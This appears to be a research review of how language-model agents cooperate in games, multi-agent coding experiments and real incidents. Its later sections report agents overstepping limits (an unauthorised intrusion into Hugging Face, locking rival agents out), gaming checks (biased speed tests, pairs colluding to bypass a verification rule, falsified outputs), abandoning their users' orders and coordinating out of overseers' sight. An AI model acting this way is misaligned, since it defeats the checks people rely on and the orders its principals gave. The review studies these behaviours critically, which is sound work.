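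The study offers four possible explanations for its results but can't separate them. The story and the persona stay the same when the penalties change, so their weight relative to the penalties may shift. Fractional payoffs are rare in text, and language models split them into pieces differently from whole numbers. Companies also train their language models differently after the initial training on text. Finally, the language models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

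Results also varied with the prompt's language. In every language model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and in four of the five models it was largest in English. No language produced the most cooperation in every model. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the goal differently, so the comparison is between five prompts, and the study does not attribute the differences to language or culture alone.

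### Prose, bullets or a table

Changing only the layout of a prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had two copies of a language model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both copies received the same persona, a strategic player who seeks the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. The persona was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a small table, and each condition had 30 runs. Replacing the paragraph with bullets lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2.

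The May study did not adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons. A fuller analysis in October by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, did so and found much the same. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of its moves with the prose persona and in 23 per cent with the bullets. These are the changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

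| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prose to bullets** | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
| **Prose to table** | −1 | −14 | −36 | −8 |
| **Bullets to table** | +74 | +63 | 0 | −6 |

The prose and bullet versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout. In the prose, the agent is to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the last bullet reads "stay strategic and competitive". The table repeats the bullets word for word and adds only a label to each line, such as "Goal" or "Style", so comparing these two versions best isolates the effect of format. Switching between them changed GPT-5.2's result by 74 points and Claude's by 63. Gemini behaved the same with both, so the drop from its prose result may have come from the wording.

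Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and described the game in three ways. The standard version named the Prisoner's Dilemma. A moralised version framed the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, and a third described the actions in terms of risk. The moralised version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard one. In the other three language models, cooperation differed by no more than 9 points between any two versions.

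GPT-5.2's cooperation rate could rise by 19 points only if it was at most 81 per cent under the standard description. In the format experiment, the model cooperated 98 per cent of the time with what should have been the same prose persona. Some other difference between the two set-ups must account for this gap of at least 17 points.

The way the prompt presented past rounds mattered less. Ye and colleagues showed the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference between formats was 6 points for GPT-5.2, 3 for Claude, 1 for DeepSeek and 14 for Gemini, though Gemini's runs varied so much that its difference could be chance.

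### When both players are language models

When an agent's behaviour changes, its partner may react, which could make a small effect larger. To measure this, Ye and colleagues had each language model play against four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, constant cooperation, constant defection and random moves. They averaged the absolute change in cooperation across the four strategies, then subtracted this average from the absolute change when two copies of the model played each other. The result is positive if interaction amplified the effect and negative if interaction weakened it.

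If a change of format makes a tit-for-tat agent defect in the first of ten rounds, it cooperates in one fewer round against constant cooperation, constant defection or random moves, a change of 10 points. Against a tit-for-tat player that opens by cooperating, the two take turns defecting, so the agent's cooperation rate drops from 100 to 50 per cent. The average change across these four opponents is 20 points. Two copies of the agent both open by defecting and never cooperate, a change of 100 points, so the amplification is 80 points.

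Part of this comes from changing both copies instead of one. If only one copy had received the new format, its rate would have fallen by 50 points. Ye and colleagues' measure also combines the effect of changing one copy with the effect of changing the other, because both received the new persona. Changing the format for one copy at a time would separate the two effects.

The results depended on which formats they compared. The table shows the size of the change in cooperation, in percentage points:

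| | Prose and bullets: fixed strategies | Prose and bullets: two copies | Prose and table: fixed strategies | Prose and table: two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Interaction does not generally make language models more sensitive to the set-up. Ye and colleagues highlight the comparison between prose and bullets, where interaction amplified the effect in three of the four models. But between prose and table, interaction nearly eliminated a large effect in GPT-5.2 and reduced it in Claude. Across all the comparisons of persona, framing and memory, interaction amplified the effect in 9 of 48 cases, weakened it in 15 and made no detectable difference in the other 24. The study did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few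 of the 9 increases and 15 decreases may be due to chance.

The first round also raises a doubt about the comparison. In the May experiments, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose when its opponent always cooperated. A player can earn only 3 to 5 points a round against such an opponent, so with the table GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Yet in the October results, two copies with the same table cooperated in about 97 per cent of their moves, which would have been impossible if both had defected in the first of ten rounds. Because an agent has no history to react to in the first round, the prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the information they gave about the opponent. If so, the measure reflects differences in the prompts as well as in the partners.

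### A robustness score without new runs

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a single score for this kind of stability. It compares how often a language model chooses each action when the same game is presented with two different stories. The score is 1 if the frequencies are identical and 0 if the language model always cooperates in one story and never in the other.

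They did not run any language models. Their data come from a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played four games 300 times under each of several stories. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues kept two of the stories, a business meeting and a conversation between friends, and estimated the cooperation rates from the published charts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the story made a very large difference:

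| | Business meeting | Conversation between friends |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 9% | 32% |
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 99% |
| **Llama 2** | 3% | 91% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues got their main result, an average score of 0.783, by assuming that the true sensitivity was 30 per cent lower than the charts showed. They therefore multiplied each score's distance from 1 by 0.7. This adjustment raises GPT-4's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma from about 0.05 to about 0.34. It also means that no language model could score below 0.30, even if a change of story completely reversed its behaviour.

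The result is therefore a mixed claim, since it applies an assumed reduction to measured behaviour. Without the reduction, the average score would be about 0.69, and the friendly story would raise cooperation by 44 percentage points instead of the reported 31. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call the reduction a deliberately conservative stress test and say it is not an estimate of their error in reading the charts. It is conservative as a test of whether stories matter at all, but it makes the agents look more stable than they were in the measurements.

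The reported 95 per cent interval, from 0.774 to 0.790, covers only the chance variation in 300 games per condition. It does not account for mistakes in reading the charts or for the choice of a 30 per cent reduction. A 10 per cent reduction would have produced a score of about 0.72, and a 50 per cent reduction about 0.85.

A high score also doesn't mean that an agent plays well, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues stress. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.967, because it rarely cooperated in either story. An agent that ignored the game would score 1. The language models tested are now old, so the scores are better evidence that a story can change an agent's choices than of how much it changes the choices of current agents.

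### Familiar games and literal instructions

Language models are trained on many texts about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may recognise the game and repeat a standard answer without working through the payoffs. It's hard to predict whether this would raise or lower cooperation, because those texts contain both the argument for defecting and praise for tit-for-tat. The evidence that models repeat standard answers is also indirect.

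Ye and colleagues described the game in three ways, and only the standard description named it. For each of the four language models, cooperation differed by at most 8 points between that version and the one about risk, so the name alone seems to matter little. But all three versions kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in many texts about the game. The unusual behaviour with fractional penalties could also come from relying on familiar numbers, though there are several other possible explanations.

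The Prisoner's Delight, another of Lorè and Heydari's games, is a better test. Its table is similar, but cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. In the business story, GPT-4 never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always cooperated in the Prisoner's Delight. Llama 2's cooperation rate was 3 per cent in the first game and 86 per cent in the second, while GPT-3.5's rose only from 9 to 19 per cent. GPT-4 and Llama 2 therefore did not defect merely because a table looked like a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could still have recognised both games, since the Prisoner's Delight is also in the literature. A stronger test would use a new game with unusual payoffs, change one number so that a different action becomes dominant, and check whether the agent's choice changes too.

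A low cooperation rate may show that the agent is following instructions. Most of the prompts in these studies, including those in *CoopEval*, instruct the agent to maximise its own points. Adding a goal of this kind lowered contributions in the study by Huynh and colleagues. A low rate under such an instruction is therefore evidence of obedience and some skill at the game, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would behave if its user had not set a goal.

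Obedience doesn't explain the effect of format, however. Every version of the prompt in the experiments by Ye and colleagues included an instruction to maximise points, yet GPT-5.2's cooperation ranged from 23 to 98 per cent. That instruction doesn't settle which action to take, because the action that earns the most in a repeated game depends on how the partner will respond. The format may have changed what the agents expected, or how literally they took the order to look for patterns to exploit. Asking them before the first move what they expect their partner to do would help to decide between these explanations.

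### Sensitivity as a property of the agents

Arguably, none of this is a flaw in the measurements, because agents in use also receive a persona in some format and language, with amounts in some unit. If an agent stops cooperating when a company writes its instructions as bullets, that is a fact about the agent. People are sensitive to descriptions too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people's cooperation in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

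Ye and colleagues consider a similar objection, that every empirical method is sensitive to something. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed ways to check for this sensitivity, and they propose a checklist for simulations with language models. The checklist separates changes that matter to the claim from changes that should not. Presenting the game as a conversation between friends may give an agent a reason to cooperate that the payoff table leaves out. An agent that responds to that reason is not necessarily making a mistake, and the researcher should report the story along with the cooperation rate. It is much harder to see why an agent should cooperate more when the same four instructions are in a table instead of a list.

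The reply is right that the sensitivity belongs to the agents, but that sensitivity means a cooperation rate describes a language model together with its prompt, payoffs and partner. "GPT-5.2 cooperates 98 per cent of the time" is a finding about GPT-5.2 only if the sentence also gives the rest of the set-up. Comparing two conditions within one set-up is safer, but the difference may not hold in another. For example, the "cooperative" persona raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 21 points at larger scales and lowered it by 22 points at the smallest.

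Averaged over languages and personas, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than Claude or Qwen at all ten scales in the scaling experiment. Its cooperation rate never fell below 68 per cent, while theirs never reached 50 per cent. This ordering may not hold in other games or with other prompts. Grok's rank changed with the scale, and it was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another.

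## Cooperation observed in open-ended tasks and incidents

All the games so far had defined payoffs for each choice. Companies seldom define payoffs when they ask agents to build software or check each other's work. Researchers who observe this work can count finished tasks, conflicts and broken rules, but they have to work out the incentives themselves before they can call any of it cooperation.

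### Eighty agents and one fantasy game

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect only once someone merges it into the main version.

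Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and "code sharing", the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written. Anthropic weighted each file by the share of it that the agent wrote. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, while an agent whose files no other agent edited scores 0.

| | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
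|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6** | Few, with a steep fall as groups grew | Agents changed the same files but often got in each other's way |
| **Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview** | Most | Very low |
| **Sonnet 5** | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates, which Anthropic attributes to the agents avoiding conflicts by hardly working together. Keeping to separate files can also be a sensible way to organise a project, and the finished games don't show whether it was in this case, because all of them were bad. It made little difference whether the prompt assigned the agents to teams or made one of them chief executive.

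All the agents in these groups had the same job, so none had a reason to hold back. The merge rate therefore measures skill at coordinating, which even a willing agent can lack. Another Anthropic experiment separates skill from willingness more clearly. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among individual agents. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other language models between 17 and 36 per cent.

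Even when a group of agents succeeds, cooperation may not be the reason. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while the separate agents were limited to assigned sections. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections. Within them, the group and the separate agents found about as many flaws for the same amount of text processed.

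### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also deliberately created a conflict similar to one it had seen in actual use. It told each of three copies of a language model to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents typically mistook one another for saboteurs and began to obstruct each other's work while protecting their own.

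Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per language model and sorted them by outcome. Some ended in a truce, when all three agents agreed on a resolution, some by force, when one agent shut the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

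If Mythos 5's true rate in this scenario were below about 94 per cent, 120 runs would be unlikely to produce this figure by chance. But the figure describes how the runs ended, and in some of them one Mythos 5 agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. A measure of the damage the agents did along the way could rank the language models differently. Every run also used the same scenario and three copies of the same language model, so the figure doesn't show how Mythos 5 would treat a different model.

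It is also unclear what game the agents were playing. If each agent cared only about completing its own order, standing down would earn it nothing, the same as fighting forever, so an agent with any chance of winning would have no reason to agree to a truce. Agents that made peace must have cared about something their orders left out, such as keeping the program usable. One Mythos Preview agent hesitated to lock the others out because this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Such a truce is good conduct, but it differs from conditional cooperation in a repeated game, where each player holds back because the other would retaliate.

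In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their dispute peacefully by agreeing to compare the speed of their versions and choose the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their orders without asking the people who had given them the work.

### Copies that choose alike

When 30 copies of one language model started on an early version of the fantasy game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch exactly the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

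The argument for cooperating with a similar partner assumes that both will make the same choice, but that choice could equally be to defect. In one of Anthropic's experiments, copies of the same model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Something similar happened when agents shared a queue for a system with limited capacity. An agent that sends requests more often gets ahead, but if all of them do, the queue clogs. This is close to a social dilemma, even though nobody specified payoffs. Agents without another way to coordinate sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

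Similarity among agents also reduces how much a researcher can learn from a large group. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of r, n agents give roughly as much information about the average choice as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents. With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent agents. Anthropic expects agents in actual use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

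### A rule that pairs learned to break

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, gave two agents a rule that they could follow only by giving something up. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reused this environment in *PROVE* and described it in detail. In each of ten episodes, each agent completed a task and then accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received a complete log of its partner's actions. These logs were usually thousands of characters long, but the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the rule always required them to reject.

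Accepting the work earned more points on average than rejecting it. Whenever either agent's verdict matched whether the work was actually correct, both agents got 10 points. The work was correct about 87 per cent of the time in Luo and colleagues' runs, so each acceptance added an average of 8.7 points to each agent's reward, and each rejection added 1.3. The agents' instructions were to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy", so they were still required to follow the policy when breaking it would earn more points.

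According to Luo and colleagues, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of the original study's runs, which covered ten language models. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that joint rule-breaking became the norm in 79 per cent of the runs and occurred in 66 per cent of all episodes.

Shi and colleagues counted an episode as collusion whenever both agents accepted each other's work, so these figures do not show how often the agents made an agreement. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to do this in 90 per cent of their runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually started accepting and the other followed. In most cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agents each decided to accept without discussing it.

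The agents did not need an agreement, because accepting earns each of them more points regardless of what its partner does. Neither is tempted to betray the other, so they do not face a social dilemma. Unlike sellers who collude on prices, they need no threat of punishment to keep accepting. This harms whoever relies on the checks.

### What happens when the reward changes

Several explanations fit a rate of 93.6 per cent. The agents might have misunderstood the rule, felt goodwill towards their partner, considered the rule void because it was unworkable, or only wanted the points. Running more pairs in the same set-up would not help to choose between these explanations, but changing the reward could, because they predict different behaviour under a different reward.

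Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a shorter version of the game with three language models, one of which the original study had also tested. For each one, 15 pairs played without any reward. For the other conditions, Cahyono saved the history of 15 pairs that had both accepted twice, then continued each history in several ways. Differences between these conditions can't come from having picked different pairs. The table shows how often both agents accepted:

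| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never rewarded** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, and agents are told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for accepting without the log** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **The same penalty, with a message naming the violation** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
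| **Reward stops, and both memories are erased** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that were never rewarded did not break the rule together even once, although misunderstanding, goodwill and an unworkable rule were all present for them too. The reward was needed to start the behaviour, but pairs that had picked up the habit within ten episodes kept it up without the reward.

Wanting points doesn't explain the rest of the table either. With the penalty, accepting earns at most 0 points even if the partner's work is certain to be correct, and rejecting never earns less than 0. Agents that only wanted points should have switched to rejecting, but most agents kept accepting. However, they had only four episodes to notice the change, and in one condition nobody explained it.

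Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for any acceptance, whether or not the work was correct. Rzeczpospolita reports that joint rule-breaking with Gemini 3.7 Flash then fell from 72 per cent to zero, although agents that wanted points would have accepted more often. One explanation is that the original reward also indicated to agents that their rejections had been wrong and their acceptances right, which gave them an argument for relaxing the rule. A reward for any acceptance gives no such information. However, this result is for one language model, and the agents might also have been suspicious of such an odd reward.

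The agents' private notes support this explanation. After being told that a rejection was wrong, Luo and colleagues' untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78 per cent of cases. They accepted without the log in the next episode after 72 per cent of such notes, but rarely did so without such a note.

Luo and colleagues then trained the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to base its verdicts on whether the log had arrived. Joint rule-breaking fell from 65 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent, although the prompts, memory and reward stayed the same, so the incentive alone evidently doesn't determine what agents do. When a trained agent played an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts and the untrained one in 69 per cent. Both rates were close to those each agent showed with a partner of its own kind. Agents whose cooperation depended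 on reciprocity would have adjusted more to their partner.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own test task, but some gave up their runs to help the others, even though they could expect to fail their own tasks as a result. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning to find out why they did this.

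Agents might sacrifice their runs because they care about the whole group's reward, perhaps after being trained with a shared reward. Suppose an agent has a chance s of passing its own task, and sacrificing its run would raise the chance of each of n other agents by g. An agent that wants as many passes as possible across the group would sacrifice its run if ng is greater than s. If s is 5 per cent, n is 100 and g is 1 percentage point, the other agents gain one pass on average, while the agent gives up an average of 0.05 passes.

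Alternatively, the agents may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role in making them defer to others. Wijk and colleagues also say that the agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, but their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

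One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should obey the collective. Others volunteered information that could no longer benefit them and called this altruistic. An agent that had proposed a risky experiment abandoned it after deciding that the danger to its own task outweighed what the others would learn, which looks more like calculation than obedience.

Most of these cases don't distinguish between the explanations, because the requests came with reasons. One reluctant agent received a message that urged it to keep a promise and claimed that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. Several agents also believed that they had already ruined their own chances. If s is close to zero, an agent loses almost nothing by giving up, and even slight goodwill or a weak habit of obedience would be enough to make it do so.

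An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying the request and the benefit independently, while giving every agent the same good chance of passing its own task:

| | If agents care about a group reward | If agents comply with peers |
|---|---|---|
| **A peer asks, and the group would gain a lot** | Gives up its run | Gives up its run |
| **A peer asks, and the group would gain almost nothing** | Continues | Gives up its run |
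| **Nobody asks, but the group would gain a lot** | Gives up its run | Continues |

The last two rows are the informative ones. An agent could also do both, giving up its run in all three cases. The experiment would show what triggers a sacrifice but not how the agent learned to make one, because training with a shared reward can itself teach obedience if groups do better when their members follow a coordinator. Finding out how the agent learned would require training some agents with a shared reward but no instructions from peers, and others with instructions from peers but only individual rewards.

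### What an incident can refute

Wijk and colleagues also counted agents' motives for joining the intrusion. Among 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how their tasks would be scored, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several motives. The counts do not cover motives for giving up a run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two language models involved in the incident, classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

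The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 96 contained output that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July.

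The incident is even harder to turn into a rate. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with each other joined the intrusion, which is 58 per cent. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 out of 20,000, for example, would be 3.5 per cent. Anderson thinks the agents were unlikely to find each other unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those 1,200 were not a typical sample. The 700 also did not decide independently. They read each other's messages, and many joined work that others had begun, so for some purposes the whole intrusion counts as a single observation.

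Incidents also come to light because something went wrong, and nobody publishes a report about agents that had the same opportunity and ignored it. A serious incident can occur even if the tendency to collaborate in this way is very rare. If only one agent in 10,000 were inclined to start such a collaboration, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in a batch of 50,000 independent agents.

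The agents were also unusual in that, according to OpenAI, they ran under reduced safeguards and an internal research model mainly drove the incident. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Anderson also describes unauthorised coordination by Anthropic's Mythos 5, copies of which coordinated across separate runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. He considers that case less serious, and nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

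The July incident still refutes the claims that language model agents would never give up their own task for other agents and that hundreds of them could not work together without a person organising it. One well-documented case is enough for that, just as Anthropic's migration runs refute the claim that copies of one language model will always get along. The incident does not refute narrower claims, such as that publicly released models will not behave this way with their normal safeguards on, because the agents involved did not meet those conditions. Establishing how often agents sacrifice their own tasks would require counting every run in which they had the chance, including those in which they did not do so.

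## How to test whether a result generalises

Counting every run in which agents had the chance to cooperate would give a rate for one system over one period. Researchers usually want to make claims that also cover other language models, partners or tasks. They can test a broader claim by stating exactly which conditions it covers, changing those conditions and checking whether the claim still holds. They need to state the claim first because it determines which changes would test it.

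### State the claim and its conditions

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had three small language models play games that more than 500 people had played at a Barcelona games festival in 2014. Each game had two players and one round. Mutual cooperation earned 10 points and mutual defection 5. Varying the payoffs for a lone cooperator (S) and a lone defector (T) gave 121 games. Some were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while in others cooperating earned more whatever the other player did.

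Only one of the three language models behaved much like the people. Across the games, Llama's cooperation rates correlated with the human rates at 0.89, compared with 0.79 for Qwen and 0.70 for Mistral. Equilibrium theory, without any language model, reached 0.78. Stated with its conditions, the claim would be that one small Llama model, given carefully revised prompts, cooperates in roughly the same single-round, two-player games as visitors to a games festival. This is much narrower than the title, but it lets other researchers see what to vary.

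The wider claim would also conflict with other evidence. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, language models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Llama, by contrast, cooperated less than people did, at an average rate of 40 per cent against 48.

Researchers also need to decide what the claim is for. Ye and colleagues distinguish three purposes in TRAILS, the framework behind their checklist. An exploratory claim suggests something worth studying, for example that agents may cooperate more under contracts. A mechanism claim gives a cause, such as payments that make cooperation the better choice. A policy claim supports a decision, such as requiring marketplaces to offer contracts.

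Ye and colleagues ask only that exploratory claims come with evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or language model. Claims about mechanisms must also hold under changes to the agents, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the measurement method. Policy claims need the strongest audits because people may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast. The requirements are also stricter when a simulation is open-ended or concerns a field such as public health.

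### List what the result assumes

TRAILS sorts the choices behind a simulation into three levels:

| Level | Choices that could affect the result |
|---|---|
| **Agent** | Language model and settings, persona, goals and reasoning, memory |
| **Interaction** | Who meets whom, what they can see and do, how an intervention works |
| **System** | Network or institution, size and make-up of the population |

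Ye and colleagues divide these assumptions into eight dimensions and add five for presentation: format, order of instructions, wording, how past events are shown, and the sequence of the interaction. Mixed claims depend on further assumptions, such as the rule for how users copy each other.

The list should also include the steps between an agent's reply and the recorded choice. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared after they asked Llama to reason in steps and used Qwen to discard answers with logical mistakes and read the choice from the rest. They had also rewritten the original instructions until the answers seemed plausible, and added that a player's prize depended only on that player's own points. Llama's resemblance to people therefore depends on help that the human players didn't get.

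A smaller assumption of this kind concerns replies that software can't read. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* counted such a reply as defection after three failed attempts. This rule can only lower the cooperation rate, and the experimenters required that it apply to no more than 2 per cent of decisions.

### Change the assumptions

Researchers can test a result by changing the situation, for example with a new network or a larger group, or by changing only how the situation is presented. If the result depends on the situation, they can add that condition to the claim. If it depends on the presentation, they have reason to doubt that they measured what they meant to. For example, changing the persona format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 points.

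Ye and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state the claim, sort the planned changes into these two kinds, and write down in advance what results would preserve the claim. After the runs, researchers report how sensitive the result was to the changes and define the claim's scope. The verdict is "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". Sorting the changes beforehand matters because a researcher who has already seen an awkward result may be tempted to call the change that produced it a new condition.

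One such test used a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. When the network began with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interaction between such agents rose from 46 to 54 per cent. Changing which side held the best-connected positions moved the share only between 69 and 76 per cent. The claim that agents interact mostly with their own side therefore still holds when the best-connected side changes, but it has to specify the kind of network.

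No study can test every combination of choices. Two options for each of the 13 dimensions would give 8,192 combinations, and running each one 30 times would take 245,760 simulations. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the proposed cause. They also recommend testing several options for each choice, and testing several families of language models before making claims about language models in general.

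Changing one design choice at a time can still miss effects that depend on a combination of choices, such as the effect of Claude Haiku 4.5's persona, which reversed when penalties were tiny. A study with a limited budget could instead test a few dozen randomly chosen combinations, which would cover more of the possible set-ups than comparing each change with one standard version.

### Try new partners and new situations

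Even a thorough audit can overstate how well agents perform if their designers have adjusted them to the test. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest that used unfamiliar situations and partners to reduce this problem. The contest took place in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and had 197 participants, with 25 teams submitting agents. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote the software around it, such as its memory and prompts.

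The agents played in five text-based settings:

- friends choosing a pub, each with a favourite
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants in a reality show playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the evaluation used 14 that they had not seen, with different times, places and numbers of players, and with unfamiliar characters written by the organisers. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether they would keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to recognise and adapt to other players' customs. Some scenarios included partners who offered no real opportunity to cooperate, so an agent could not do well by cooperating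 blindly. The best agents also played each other.

Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible result in a scenario to 1 for the best. The average was 0.426, although it approached 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent. The average is not a cooperation rate. A score of 1 may also have been impossible in some scenarios, because a visitor can't control what the majority does.

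Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it would require. A requirement to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also got distracted from their task or lost sight of their goals.

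The labels can't fully explain the failures. In the published list, only the pub setting has the coordination label and only the reality show has the label for following conventions, so low scores in those settings could reflect something else about them.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. If the organisers had published only those scores, readers would have overestimated how well the agents cooperated in new situations. The contest's own scores are also limited, because they compare 25 pieces of software built around one small language model that is now old. Current models might do much better in the same scenarios.

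Varying the language model is a separate test. In one design, Huynh and colleagues had every possible pair of their five language models play together, for a total of 1,500 games. The language models in the scaling study played only with copies of themselves, so that study can't show whether they would cooperate less with unfamiliar partners, as the pricing algorithms did.

### Predict before measuring

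Researchers who know the answer can keep revising a set-up until it produces that answer, even without meaning to. Cera Palatsi and colleagues avoided this in the second part of their study. They had Llama play 320 further games with payoffs that the original experiment had not used. They then preregistered a human experiment on these games, publishing its design before anyone had collected the data.

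The new games can separate Llama's predictions from those of equilibrium theory. Mutual cooperation again earns 10 points and mutual defection 5. Suppose first that a lone cooperator gets 18 points and a lone defector 20. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each cooperates with probability x, chosen so that both actions earn the same on average:

10x + 18(1 − x) = 20x + 5(1 − x).

This gives x = 13/23, or about 57 per cent. Swapping the payoffs of 18 and 20 gives x = 15/23, or about 65 per cent, so equilibrium theory predicts a small rise. Llama's simulations suggest a much larger one, because Llama mostly cooperated in games where a lone cooperator earned at least as much as a lone defector, and much less in games like the original.

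As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of these predictions with human players. The study has therefore shown that Llama can reproduce known results, but not that it can predict human cooperation in new games.

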